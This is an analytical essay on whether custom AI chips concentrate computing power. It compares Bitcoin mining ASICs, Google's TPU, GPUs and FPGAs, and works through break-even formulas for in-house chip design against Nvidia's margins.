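Large companies gained their advantage from running the chips. At the average historical growth rate of mining difficulty, a machine earned more than 56% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. A late delivery could therefore destroy most of a machine's value, and large operators negotiated to receive the first batches. Companies that both designed chips and ran data centers had a further advantage. They could design the chip, its enclosure and the building together, and start using chips without first packaging them, testing them against a promised specification and shipping them to customers. There had been more than 37 ASIC projects, but by 2017 the two main publicly known contenders at the leading edge were BitFury and Bitmain.

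The resulting concentration is hard to measure because most miners join pools, which combine their members' hashing and share the rewards. Wang and Liu found that mining power was evenly spread in the early days and highly skewed by 2014, but the largest "miners" they counted were pools. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, avoided this problem by tracing payments from the 20 largest pools to individual miners. The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of capacity, and about 50 miners, or 0.1% of the total, controlled close to half. Concentration rose when the price of bitcoin fell, as expected if the least efficient miners switch off first.

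Makarov and Schoar estimate that China held between 60% and 80% of Bitcoin mining capacity from 2015 to April 2020. The world's total hash rate dropped sharply when the Chinese government cracked down on mining in 2021, but it ended the year 18% higher than it started. In a Cambridge survey of 49 companies with nearly half of the global hash rate, the United States accounts for 75.4% of the reported activity. American companies were overrepresented, however, and the survey report cites another estimate of 36%. The industry can evidently move between countries within about a year and remain an industry of large companies.

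The supply of mining machines is more concentrated than mining itself. Bitmain made 82% of the hardware in the Cambridge survey, weighted by hash rate, and the top three manufacturers made over 99%. Most of these machines were for sale, so specialized chips can concentrate computing even when anyone can buy them. The four largest mining pools direct more than 75% of hashing, but this may overstate concentration because, according to the survey report, miners own their machines and can move them to another pool almost instantly.

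### Mining designed to resist custom chips

Designers of other cryptocurrencies tried to keep ordinary computers competitive, usually by choosing a puzzle that needs a lot of memory. An ASIC can do arithmetic far more efficiently than a GPU, but its maker has to buy much the same memory chips as everyone else, which shrinks the ASIC's advantage.

Litecoin, launched in 2011, used a memory-dependent function called scrypt, but its designers set the memory requirement low, and scrypt ASICs were on the market within about three years. Ethereum used a more demanding function. Bitmain announced an ASIC for it in 2018, yet GPUs still did a large part of Ethereum mining until the network abandoned mining in 2022. Monero changed its algorithm repeatedly, which made existing ASICs useless, and in 2019 adopted a function that suits general-purpose CPUs.

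These attempts show that a custom chip's advantage depends on the calculation, and that frequent changes to the calculation deter people from building one. They did less to reduce concentration, because a company with cheap electricity can fill a warehouse with GPUs just as it can with ASICs.

### When custom chips concentrate computing

| Case | Change in the chips | Who could compute afterwards | Main reason |
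|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe to PC | Toward standard processors | Individuals | Chips became cheap through the number made, whatever the size of the computer |
| Supercomputers | Custom, then standard, then GPUs added | More institutions, with the largest machines still in few hands | The total cost of the largest machines |
| Smartphones | Toward custom systems-on-chip | Billions of people | Makers sold the chips inside a mass-market product |
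| Bitcoin mining | Toward ASICs | Mainly large companies | A hash is worth the same wherever a miner computes it, and large operators had lower costs |

The table suggests that custom chips spread computing when companies sell them inside devices that many people want to own, and concentrate it when buyers do not care which machine produced the output and when returns grow with scale. This rule comes from the same few cases it explains, and each half rests mainly on one of them. It still fits the cases better than the simple expectation that custom chips centralize computing, which the smartphone contradicts.

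Training a frontier model is closer to Bitcoin mining. Users of a model have no reason to care where its developer trained it, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Cheap power and early access to new chips help an AI developer much as they help a miner. In one respect, training favors concentration even more than mining does, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange intermediate results. Miners need to exchange almost nothing, so pools can combine thousands of small contributors.

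Two differences weaken the comparison between AI training and Bitcoin mining. The Bitcoin reward is fixed, so when one miner expands, the others earn less, while the market for AI can grow. A hash also has no further use once a miner has found it, but anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it without paying to train it again.

Inference has features of both cases. For the most capable models it resembles mining, a comparison Taylor made in 2017, because an answer is equally useful from any data center. As demand for computing grows with the number of users, data centers eventually cost so much to run that special chips pay for themselves. Taylor cited Google's neural-network ASICs as an example. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (2018) develops the idea of "ASIC Clouds", data centers built around large arrays of such chips. Greenberger's point about the busiest hour also applies,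 since a provider with customers in many time zones can keep its machines busy for more of the day than a person can keep a laptop busy.

For smaller models, inference can resemble the smartphone. A phone or laptop can run them on a chip that its owner bought for other reasons, without a network connection and without sending private data to anyone. Home miners were driven out because mining gets harder as other people's machines improve, which makes older machines worthless, but a laptop's answers remain just as useful when data centers get faster. The personal computer displaced time-sharing without ever matching the speed of a mainframe, because it was fast enough for what most people wanted to do. Inference could disperse in the same way for tasks that a smaller model does well enough, while the most capable models would stay in data centers as long as they are too large for ordinary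 devices.

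## What GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs gain and give up

Custom chips can keep the most capable AI in their owners' hands only if they do the work much more cheaply than merchant chips and stay useful long enough to repay their design cost. Their advantage comes from leaving out circuitry that general-purpose chips need, but later models may need some of that circuitry.

### Where the gains come from

A CPU has to cope with any program, so it spends much of its silicon and energy on fetching instructions, guessing what will come next and moving numbers around. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* names four properties of a calculation that let a specialized chip save on this overhead:

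- Many steps can run in parallel, so the chip can fill its area with simple arithmetic units.
- The same operations recur in a predictable order, so the chip needs little circuitry for scheduling.
- The calculation needs few trips to memory for the amount of arithmetic it does.
- The answer doesn't need many digits, so each arithmetic unit can be small.

Neural networks have all four. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with simpler operations between them. Training a frontier model takes about 10^25 multiply-and-add steps.

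*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. Eight bits are usually enough for inference, but in 2017 nearly all training still needed floating-point arithmetic.

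### One matrix multiplication on three chips

Suppose a layer of a neural network has 256 inputs, 256 outputs and a table of 256 × 256 weights (the model's parameters). Each output is the sum of 256 products, so the layer needs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps.

A CPU works through these steps a few at a time. For each small group, it fetches and decodes an instruction, loads the inputs and weights from cache or main memory, does the arithmetic and stores the result. Caches and branch prediction help with unpredictable programs, but this calculation is completely predictable, so most of that hardware does nothing useful.

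A GPU removes much of the instruction overhead because one instruction drives many arithmetic units at once. According to *The Decline*, GPUs have 5 to 10 times the memory bandwidth of CPUs but take at least six times as many clock cycles to reach the closest memory. A GPU works around this delay by keeping thousands of threads in progress and switching to another while one waits. It still needs circuitry to schedule those threads, and its arithmetic units still read their inputs from storage and write their results back.

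Google's first TPU removes most of that traffic too. It loads one weight into each multiplier of a 256 × 256 grid, called a systolic array. The inputs then move across the grid from the left. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a running total, which moves on to the next multiplier in the column. Reading a large on-chip memory takes far more energy than arithmetic, and the grid reads each input only once for 256 multiplications. A single instruction can run this process for many successive sets of inputs. Control circuitry takes up just 2% of the chip.

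Once the grid is full, it finishes one such layer on every tick of a 700 MHz clock, or about every 1.4 nanoseconds. At the peak rates that Jouppi and colleagues list, an Intel server CPU of the time would need about 50 nanoseconds for the same layer, and one chip of Nvidia's K80 GPU would need about 47.

### Peak speed and sustained speed

Those figures assume every multiplier is always busy, which is rarely true. Jouppi and colleagues, Google engineers assessing their own company's chip, measured six applications that represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centers. On an unweighted geometric average, the TPU was 14.5 times as fast as the CPU and 13.2 times as fast as the GPU. Weighted by how much Google used each application, it was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Including the host computer's power, a TPU server did 14 to 16 times as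 much work per watt as a GPU server.

On peak rates, 92 trillion operations per second against 2.8 trillion, the TPU should have beaten the GPU by a factor of 33. Its real advantage was less than half that, and it varied enormously:

| Application | Share of its peak rate the TPU sustained | TPU speed relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network 1 | 13% | 16.7 times |
| Fully connected network 2 | 11% | 60 times |
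| Recurrent network 1 | 4% | 8 times |
| Recurrent network 2 | 3% | the same |
| Convolutional network 1 | 93% | 25.4 times |
| Convolutional network 2 | 15% | 26.3 times |

Memory was the main reason for the low sustained rates. In four of the six applications, the grid spent much of its time waiting for weights. The engineers calculated that giving the TPU the same kind of memory as the K80 would have roughly tripled its speed, while doubling the grid's width and height would have slowed it slightly. One recurrent network used a 600 × 600 matrix, which the existing grid covered in nine steps taking 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid would have needed four steps, but they would have taken 32 microseconds in total, with many multipliers idle.

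The GPU also fell short of its peak, in its case because of limits on response time. Chips run fastest when they process many requests together, but users won't wait for a large batch to fill. Google's first fully connected network had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds, which held the K80 to 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU to 80%.

The K80 was a weak baseline in some ways. Google ran it with its faster Boost mode off, and the 2.8 trillion figure is for one of the two chips on a card that could reach 8.7 trillion with Boost on. On average, the K80 was only 1.1 times as fast as the CPU, whereas Nvidia estimated in 2017 that GPUs sped up one image-recognition network more than 35-fold. A claim that one chip is ten times as fast as another therefore means little without the model, the response-time limit and the exact chip used for comparison.

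Comparisons of current chips often lack those details. Semiconductor Engineering's *GenAI's Breakneck Pace Is Reshaping The Semiconductor Industry* (2025) lists the leading AI chips mainly by their makers' specifications and fills some gaps by estimating 16-bit performance from 8-bit figures. It warns that a strict comparison would require running the same workload on every chip. H100-equivalents are also ratios of peak rates. If they are as far from sustained performance as Google's 2015 figures were, they could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

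The gap between peak and sustained speed should be smaller in training than in much of inference. In training, and when a model reads a prompt, the chip multiplies the same weights by many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so arithmetic speed is the limit. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and the chip must read every weight for each one, so memory bandwidth matters more than the number of multipliers. Providers recover some of the lost speed by processing many users' answers together, but the chip must still read the stored data for each conversation.

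Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Trainium and TPUs for the same models, which is indirect evidence that none of them is many times cheaper than the others in practice. But a shortage of every kind of chip could also explain this, because a developer that can't get enough of the best chip will also buy the second best.

### Why FPGAs stayed marginal

An FPGA is more flexible than a dedicated circuit but less efficient. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compares the same designs implemented on an Altera FPGA and as ASICs, using comparable 90-nanometer manufacturing processes. For designs made only of ordinary logic, the FPGA version took up about 35 times as much silicon, ran 3.4 to 4.6 times slower and used 14 times as much dynamic power, the power that circuits draw when they switch.

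Most of an FPGA consists of programmable wiring. In a similar FPGA that Kuon and Rose modeled, the parts that did the logic took up only 3.4% of the area, which alone implies that an FPGA needs at least 29 times the area of an ASIC. Because the FPGA is also slower, matching an ASIC's throughput would take at least 119 times the silicon, even if the work could be divided perfectly.

FPGA makers narrow the gap by building in "hard blocks", fixed circuits for common jobs such as multiplication and memory. Designs that used both multiplier and memory blocks were 18 times as large as the ASIC version, and Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every block on the chip might be only 4.7 times as large. The blocks did little to improve speed. These ratios are for chips from about twenty years ago, but programmable wiring still takes up space on a modern FPGA.

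Makimoto expected field-programmable chips to do well because consumer electronics needed quick launches and many product variants. AI data centers instead need huge quantities of one calculation, matrix multiplication. A new model usually arranges these multiplications differently, which its developers can do in software on a GPU, so they have little reason to rewire the chip. FPGAs are also hard to program. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes coding even simple algorithms on one as painful and time-consuming.

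FPGAs did not become the main chips for inference, the use CSET's 2020 report mostly matched them to. Peake's survey, which covers developments into 2026, lists four kinds of AI chip that have seen real deployment: GPUs, systolic arrays such as the TPU and Trainium, Cerebras's wafer-sized chip and Groq's inference chip. FPGAs are not on the list. They still suit buyers who need a small number of unusual circuits quickly, because they avoid most of the fixed design cost.

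### The cost of a fixed design

Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, but a new chip normally takes two to three years to develop. Hooker adds that hardware pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years. A chip designer therefore has to guess what models will need for the next five or six years.

The first TPU's designers tried to allow for networks "of 2015 and beyond", and partly succeeded. In July 2016 its work was 61% fully connected networks, 29% recurrent and 5% convolutional. The transformer appeared the next year. Transformers also rely on matrix multiplication, so the chip's grid could still do their main arithmetic, but its memory suited much smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, would barely fit in the chip's 8 gibibytes of main memory at one byte per weight. Reading all the weights once at 34 gigabytes per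 second would take about a quarter of a second, so the chip could generate at most about four tokens per second for a single user.

Engineers can also design for the wrong workload from the start. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading chip conference in 2016 looked at convolutional networks, which made up about 5% of Google's workload.

Software also makes it harder to switch chips. Different chips support different sets of operations, and programmers tune routines so closely to one chip that they run badly on another. Google reduced the problem by making the TPU work with TensorFlow, which its researchers already used to write their models. Those models were only 100 to 1,500 lines of code. The software that translates a model into instructions for the chip was more difficult. Google's engineers changed it frequently, and for the first 18 months the TPU used more of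 its on-chip memory than it needed, until they finished a better program for allocating it. A small company that adopts an unfamiliar chip has to do such work itself or rely on the seller.

### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

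Deep neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept the approach until the 2010s. CPUs moved data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which made networks with many layers impractical to train. GPUs removed that obstacle. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

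Specialized chips could make the hardware lottery harder for unusual ideas to win. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. The networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimized for transformers will hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

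It is hard to tell how much good research the hardware lottery has prevented because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can easily test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have disappointed even on other hardware. Algorithms can also influence which hardware succeeds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, because this creates a market for it.

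The hardware lottery partly benefits owners of specialized chips. If most of the world's AI chips favor matrix multiplication, most new models will use it, and the chips will stay useful for longer. Companies that develop models and chips together benefit most, because they can adjust either to suit the other. A company trying to overtake them with a very different kind of model has to test it on chips designed for their models.

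### GPUs absorb specialized circuits

Jouppi and colleagues expected the K80's successors to get better at inference, and Nvidia has since built much of what made the TPU special into its GPUs. Peake traces the additions:

| Year | Nvidia GPU generation | Specialized feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Volta | First Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices |
| 2018 | Turing | 8-bit and 4-bit integer arithmetic in those units |
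| 2020 | Ampere | Ability to skip zeros that occur in a set pattern |
| 2022 | Hopper | 8-bit floating point and a "Transformer Engine" |
| 2024 | Blackwell | 4-bit floating point |
| 2026 | Rubin | A separate chip, Rubin CPX, for reading long prompts |

Tensor Cores resemble the hard blocks in FPGAs, but GPUs lose less by including them, because an idle Tensor Core wastes some area while the rest of the chip still runs ordinary programs. Nvidia also kept the CUDA programming model throughout, so customers could keep most of their software.

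Buyers of merchant chips therefore get many of the benefits of specialization without designing anything. GPUs now have their own circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication, so an in-house chip is unlikely to repeat the first TPU's 13- to 15-fold lead. The remaining advantages of a custom chip are mainly savings on price and power, along with memory and networking matched to the owner's models.

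### Chips built around memory or around one model

Some designers have sought larger gains by changing where the model's weights are stored. Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips, and fills it with memory next to the arithmetic units. Semiconductor Engineering lists a peak of 125 quadrillion operations per second for the chip and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, or roughly one byte for every six operations. The first TPU could reach its peak only if it did about 1,350 operations for each byte of weights it read from main memory. Groq's chip also relied on on-chip memory, to produce answers with very little delay. On-chip memory is fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so large models have to be spread over many chips.

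Both designs can run many different models, and both found customers. By 2026, according to Peake, Cerebras was running inference for OpenAI, and Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, had obtained Groq's technology, a leading alternative to the GPU, in a $20 billion deal.

The startup Etched took a bigger risk by building Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Its launch announcement listed models the chip could not run, including the recommendation models behind Instagram's ads and the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. In return, Etched promised that Sohu would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and be an order of magnitude faster than Nvidia's next GPU.

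Etched later moved from chips for specific models to chips that support a variety of model designs, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*. Converge Digest reports that Etched's systems run DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and also Mamba, which is not a transformer. The company now attributes much of its advantage to arithmetic circuits that run at under half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy by about three-quarters, whichever model the chip runs.

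It is still uncertain how good the chip is. At the start of July 2026, Etched had released no third-party benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026). Later that month, it delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street, three years after starting work on it. Etched (2026) quotes Jane Street as pleased with the early results, but Jane Street also led Etched's latest funding round.

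Taalas has gone furthest in specializing its hardware, with a chip that has Llama 3.1 8B largely wired into it. Because the model's weights are stored as circuitry, the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory, which removes the bottleneck that held back the first TPU. But the model is far from the frontier, and a customer who wants a newer one has to buy a new chip. This could suit a company with a routine task that an old, small model does well enough. Frontier developers replace their best models several times a year, so such chips suit them badly unless that pace slows or chips become much faster to design and make.

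## The break-even volume for a custom chip

A company pays the design cost of a custom chip once and saves money on each chip it uses, so whether the chip is worth designing depends on how many the company needs. A company below the break-even volume does better to keep buying merchant chips, but it then competes against companies that can compute more cheaply on custom ones.

### Thompson and Spanuth's model

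*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* works out the break-even volume for a choice between two chips. The specialized chip is faster at the start, but it usually costs more and never improves. The universal chip, which in 2018 meant a CPU, is slower, but its user replaces it every few years with a better one. The question is which choice yields more computing for the same money. The model uses these quantities:

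- P_s and P_u are the speeds of the specialized chip and of today's universal chip, so P_s/P_u is the speed-up.
- λ is the yearly improvement in the performance per dollar of universal chips, and r = ln(1 + λ) is the same improvement as a continuous growth rate.
- m is the number of years a user keeps each universal chip.
- F is the fixed design cost of the specialized chip, and N is the number of specialized chips the maker produces.
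- κ is the cost of manufacturing one chip, assumed to be the same for both kinds.
- T is the number of years for which the price of one specialized chip would keep a user supplied with universal chips.

Over T years the specialized chip does P_s × T of work. The universal chips get faster at the rate r, so together they do P_u × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The specialized chip wins when it does at least as much work:

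P_s/P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The design cost enters through T. If a specialized chip costs three times as much as a universal one, and a universal chip lasts four years, T is twelve years. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both sellers add the same percentage markup, so the ratio of prices equals the ratio of costs. A specialized chip costs κ plus its share of the design cost, F/N. A universal chip costs κ plus a share of fixed costs, which they also set at κ because Intel's fixed and variable costs were roughly equal. That gives

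T = m × (κ + F/N)/(2κ) = (m/2)(1 + F/(κN))

The calculation uses F = $30 million, κ = $50 and m = 4 years. The value of F is for an older manufacturing process, and a leading-edge chip would have cost about $80 million. The value of κ is Intel's 2015 cost of goods sold, about $20 billion, divided by roughly 400 million processors. For λ, the calculation uses 48%, the rate for 2000–04, and 8%, the rate for 2008–13.

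For a million chips, F/(κN) is 0.6 and T is 3.2 years. At λ = 48%, the right-hand side of the inequality is almost exactly 2, so a million chips is the break-even volume for a chip twice as fast. The same calculation gives the other published results, and putting each volume into the formula for T gives the years in brackets.

| Speed-up | Break-even volume at λ = 48% | Break-even volume at λ = 8% |
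|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 (T = 16 years) | 15,000 (T = 82 years) |
| 10 times | 167,000 (T = 9 years) | 27,000 (T = 46 years) |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 (T = 3 years) | 81,000 (T = 17 years) |

The break-even volume for a custom chip falls by a factor of five to twelve when universal chips improve more slowly. The drop is largest for custom chips with the smallest speed-up, because fast-improving universal chips would catch up with them soonest.

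### The fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth build a larger argument on this result. They think that the old cycle, in which sales of universal chips paid for better ones, has gone into reverse, and they call the reversed version the fragmenting cycle:

1. Universal chips improve more slowly, because shrinking transistors has become harder and brings smaller gains.
2. Fewer people buy new ones. Existing users wait longer to upgrade, and some move to specialized chips. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four.
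3. Chipmakers have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the next generation. Investment in a leading-edge factory had been rising by 11% a year, while chip sales grew by about 5%.
4. Chipmakers therefore raise prices or delay new generations, so universal chips improve even more slowly.

Users who switch to a custom chip are slow to switch back, because they would have to pay to rewrite their software again. At the $11 per line of code that Thompson and Spanuth assume, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the fixed cost of switching.

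Specialized chips have so far helped finance progress in chip manufacturing, whereas Thompson and Spanuth expected them to deprive it of funding. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that shrinking chips beyond the 7-nanometer generation would be worth the money. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometers in late 2025, and its revenue grew 36% that year to $122.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Factories did become much more expensive, but demand for AI chips helped pay for them.

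The merchant GPU is now the universal chip of AI. A fragmenting cycle would begin if so many buyers left for in-house chips that GPU sales could no longer fund the next generation. That is a long way off, because Nvidia could lose half its sales and still pay for its next generation of chips. It reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year. Its operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion, about 8% of total revenue.

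### Testing the model on AI chips

Some of the service lives in the right-hand column of the table are unrealistically long. An order of 15,000 chips breaks even only if each chip stays in use for 82 years, and the universal chip would be faster for about the last 22 of them. The lives are this long because Thompson and Spanuth keep the specialized chip running until a buyer would have spent the same amount on universal chips. If users instead retire it after six years and can divide the work among several universal chips, the break-even volume at 8% improvement falls to about 2,600 for the 100-fold speed-up and rises to about 161,000 for the twofold one. Slower improvement still favors specialization, but the published volumes are a poor guide to how many chips a buyer needs.

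Merchant AI chips also improve much faster than the CPUs of 2008–13 did. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for about $30,700 in 2023 and that each GPU in the GB200, a version of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, sold for $33,000 to $42,000. The newer GPU does 8-bit arithmetic at about 2.5 times the H100's peak rate, so peak performance per dollar roughly doubled in two years. That is about 44% a year, close to the rate for CPUs in their best years. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) describe Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as "a step jump in performance" relative to the full cost of owning it.

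If merchant chips improve 44% a year, Thompson and Spanuth's formula implies that a specialized chip must be about 1.5 times as fast as a merchant chip to be worth building, even if its maker could sell an unlimited number. Google's seventh-generation TPU has a slightly lower peak rate than the GB200's GPU, so by this formula it would not be worth building at any volume. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and oversees their production, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

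The contradiction comes mostly from assuming equal markups. Nvidia's B200, the standalone Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Epoch AI estimates that a seventh-generation TPU costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for it. Nvidia therefore charges about 4.7 to 6.3 times its production cost, and Broadcom charges about 2.2 to 2.6 times.

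The model also excludes any chip that is slower than the merchant chip, however cheap it is, because the right-hand side of the inequality never falls below 1. Some in-house chips are slower but cheaper. Amazon's Trainium2 has two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that it costs Amazon about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100.

### A buy-or-build formula

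For AI chips, it makes more sense to compare the cost of a given amount of work. Let s be the work one custom chip does relative to one merchant chip, P the merchant chip's price (no longer a speed), and c the price the company pays for each custom chip once the design exists. Then N custom chips replace sN merchant chips, which would have cost sNP. The custom chips cost F + cN. The two bills are equal at

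N* = F/(sP − c)

The denominator is the saving on each custom chip. If sP is no larger than c, there is no saving, and no volume can repay the design cost.

Estimates of F for a leading-edge chip vary. Industry sources quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) put it at roughly half a billion dollars. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometer chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. An older IBS series in ETNews' *Increase in costs forsmaller micro-processes* gives up to $590 million at 3 nanometers and about $40 million at 28 nanometers. The $725 million figure is for a company starting from scratch, as TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains, and many chip companies can reuse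 circuit designs they already own. A company's second chip should therefore cost less than its first, which helps companies that started early.

The other inputs are P = $35,000, the middle of the reported B200 prices, and c = $12,000, Google's estimated price for its latest TPU in that series. The hardest input to estimate is s. On peak 8-bit arithmetic, the seventh-generation TPU reaches 0.92 of the GB200's GPU, and Amazon's Trainium3 about 0.5. This example uses s = 0.6, an illustrative value between the two. Each custom chip then saves $9,000, so with F = $500 million the break-even volume is about 56,000 chips. Merchant GPUs for the same work would have cost about $1.2 billion.

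The inputs come from different chips, so this describes no actual company's program. Changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| Change from the base case | Saving per custom chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,000 | 56,000 |
| Design costs $725 million | $9,000 | 81,000 |
| Custom chip reaches 0.92 of merchant speed | $20,200 | 25,000 |
| Custom chip costs $5,000, close to its manufacturing cost | $16,000 | 31,000 |
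| Merchant price falls to $22,000 | $1,200 | 417,000 |
| Merchant price falls to $20,000 or less | None | No volume is enough |

A 45% rise in the design cost raises the break-even volume by 45%. A 37% cut in the merchant price raises it more than sevenfold, because the cut removes most of the saving on each chip. The closer a custom chip's cost is to the value of the merchant chips it replaces, the more a given price change moves the break-even volume.

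### Why merchant margins drive customization

Most of the saving from a custom chip comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin, because the designer still pays for many of the same parts. Of the B200's estimated $6,400 production cost, memory accounts for $2,900, advanced packaging for $1,100 and failures during packaging for about $1,000. The logic dies, where a designer could leave out circuits that AI does not need, cost only about $900. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025.

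The base case changes if the margins are equal. At Broadcom's estimated 60% margin, a B200 would sell for about $16,000. A custom chip doing 0.6 of its work would then replace $9,600 of merchant hardware but cost $12,000, so it would not break even at any volume. A chip with the TPU's ratio of 0.92 would break even at about 184,000 units.

Nvidia therefore has considerable room to cut its prices. At $22,000, the price that raises the threshold to 417,000, a chip that costs $6,400 to make still earns a margin of about 71%. This somewhat overstates Nvidia's room, because Epoch AI leaves research and software out of the production cost, and most Blackwell revenue comes from larger systems with probably lower margins. The company's overall gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, and it forecasts 71–72% for the next one, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up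 103% YoY* (2026). A lower margin weakens the case for custom chips only if it comes from lower prices, since more expensive memory would raise the cost of custom chips too.

Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while buyers want more chips than the industry can make. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that this was still the case in November 2026. Individual models do get cheaper as they age. The estimated H100 price fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, by which time Blackwell was on sale. During a shortage, a company that cannot get enough GPUs may commission a custom chip that fails the break-even test, because its alternative is to do without.

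A custom design can pay for itself without going into large-scale production. When OpenAI began its chip project, it saw the chip mainly as leverage with suppliers, according to The Decoder. For a company buying 500,000 merchant GPUs, a discount of $1,000 each, less than 3% of the price, would repay a $500 million design. Only companies with orders large enough to worry the seller can use a chip design this way.

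Cuts in Nvidia's prices would also narrow the cost gap between companies with custom chips and everyone else. In the base case, a company using a million custom chips pays about 40% less for the same work than a buyer of merchant GPUs. At a merchant price of $22,000, it pays only about 5% less. Lower Nvidia prices would therefore make custom chips uneconomical for more companies, but would also leave those companies at a much smaller disadvantage.

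### Power and delay

The formula leaves out the cost of running the chips, which can favor either custom or purchased chips. Microsoft's Maia 200 draws up to 750 watts. Running at that power for four years, it would use about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $2,100 of electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A custom chip that did the same work on half the power would save perhaps a thousand dollars, much less than the saving on Nvidia's margin. Efficiency matters more to a company that cannot get more power for its data center, because it can use the power it saves to run more chips.

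A company needs more of the slower chips to do the same work, and each chip needs networking, cooling and floor space. If those cost $10,000 per chip regardless of speed, the base-case threshold would rise from 56,000 to 100,000. This may partly explain why Google's claimed cost advantage is smaller than the gap in chip prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Google puts the total cost of owning a seventh-generation TPU roughly 44% below that of a GB200 server. The estimated price of the TPU itself is about two-thirds below that of the Nvidia GPU.

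Delay raises the break-even volume more than electricity costs do, because a custom design is fixed while merchant chips keep improving. If merchant chips improve by 44% a year at the same price, a chip planned for s = 0.6 that arrives six months late has an s of 0.5, and its break-even volume rises from 56,000 to about 91,000. A year's delay raises it to about 194,000, and after two years the chip cannot break even at any volume.

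Custom chips are often delayed. Sending a finished design to the factory for its first chips costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, and the chip may not work on the first attempt, according to Capital Brief. Maia 200 was delayed by roughly six months, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. A company that buys merchant chips avoids this risk because it can choose among chips that already work.

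### Whether AI is making chip design cheaper

AI could make custom chips cheaper, as design software and gate arrays did in the 1980s, because much of the design cost now goes to work on code. In the IBS estimate for a 2-nanometer chip, software (about $314 million) and verification, which checks the design before manufacture (about $154 million), make up nearly two-thirds of the $725 million total. If AI tools halved both, the total would fall by about a third, to $491 million.

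Published cost estimates do not yet show such a fall. Reuters' sources gave a figure of roughly half a billion dollars in April 2026, and The Standard's later report on Anthropic's plans, *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*, gives the same figure. This is weak evidence, since news stories often repeat old estimates. Anthropic's hiring is stronger evidence. The company sells some of the best coding models in the world and could use them on chip design more cheaply than almost anyone, yet it is hiring engineers with experience across hardware and software to help design its chips. That suggests AI has not replaced the specialists, though Anthropic may need fewer of them.

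Meta plans to release a new in-house chip about every six months through 2027, while Google's first TPU took 15 months to develop. This pace is some evidence that AI has shortened the time needed to design a chip, but it isn't proof, because Meta's teams can work on several generations at once and reuse circuits between them.

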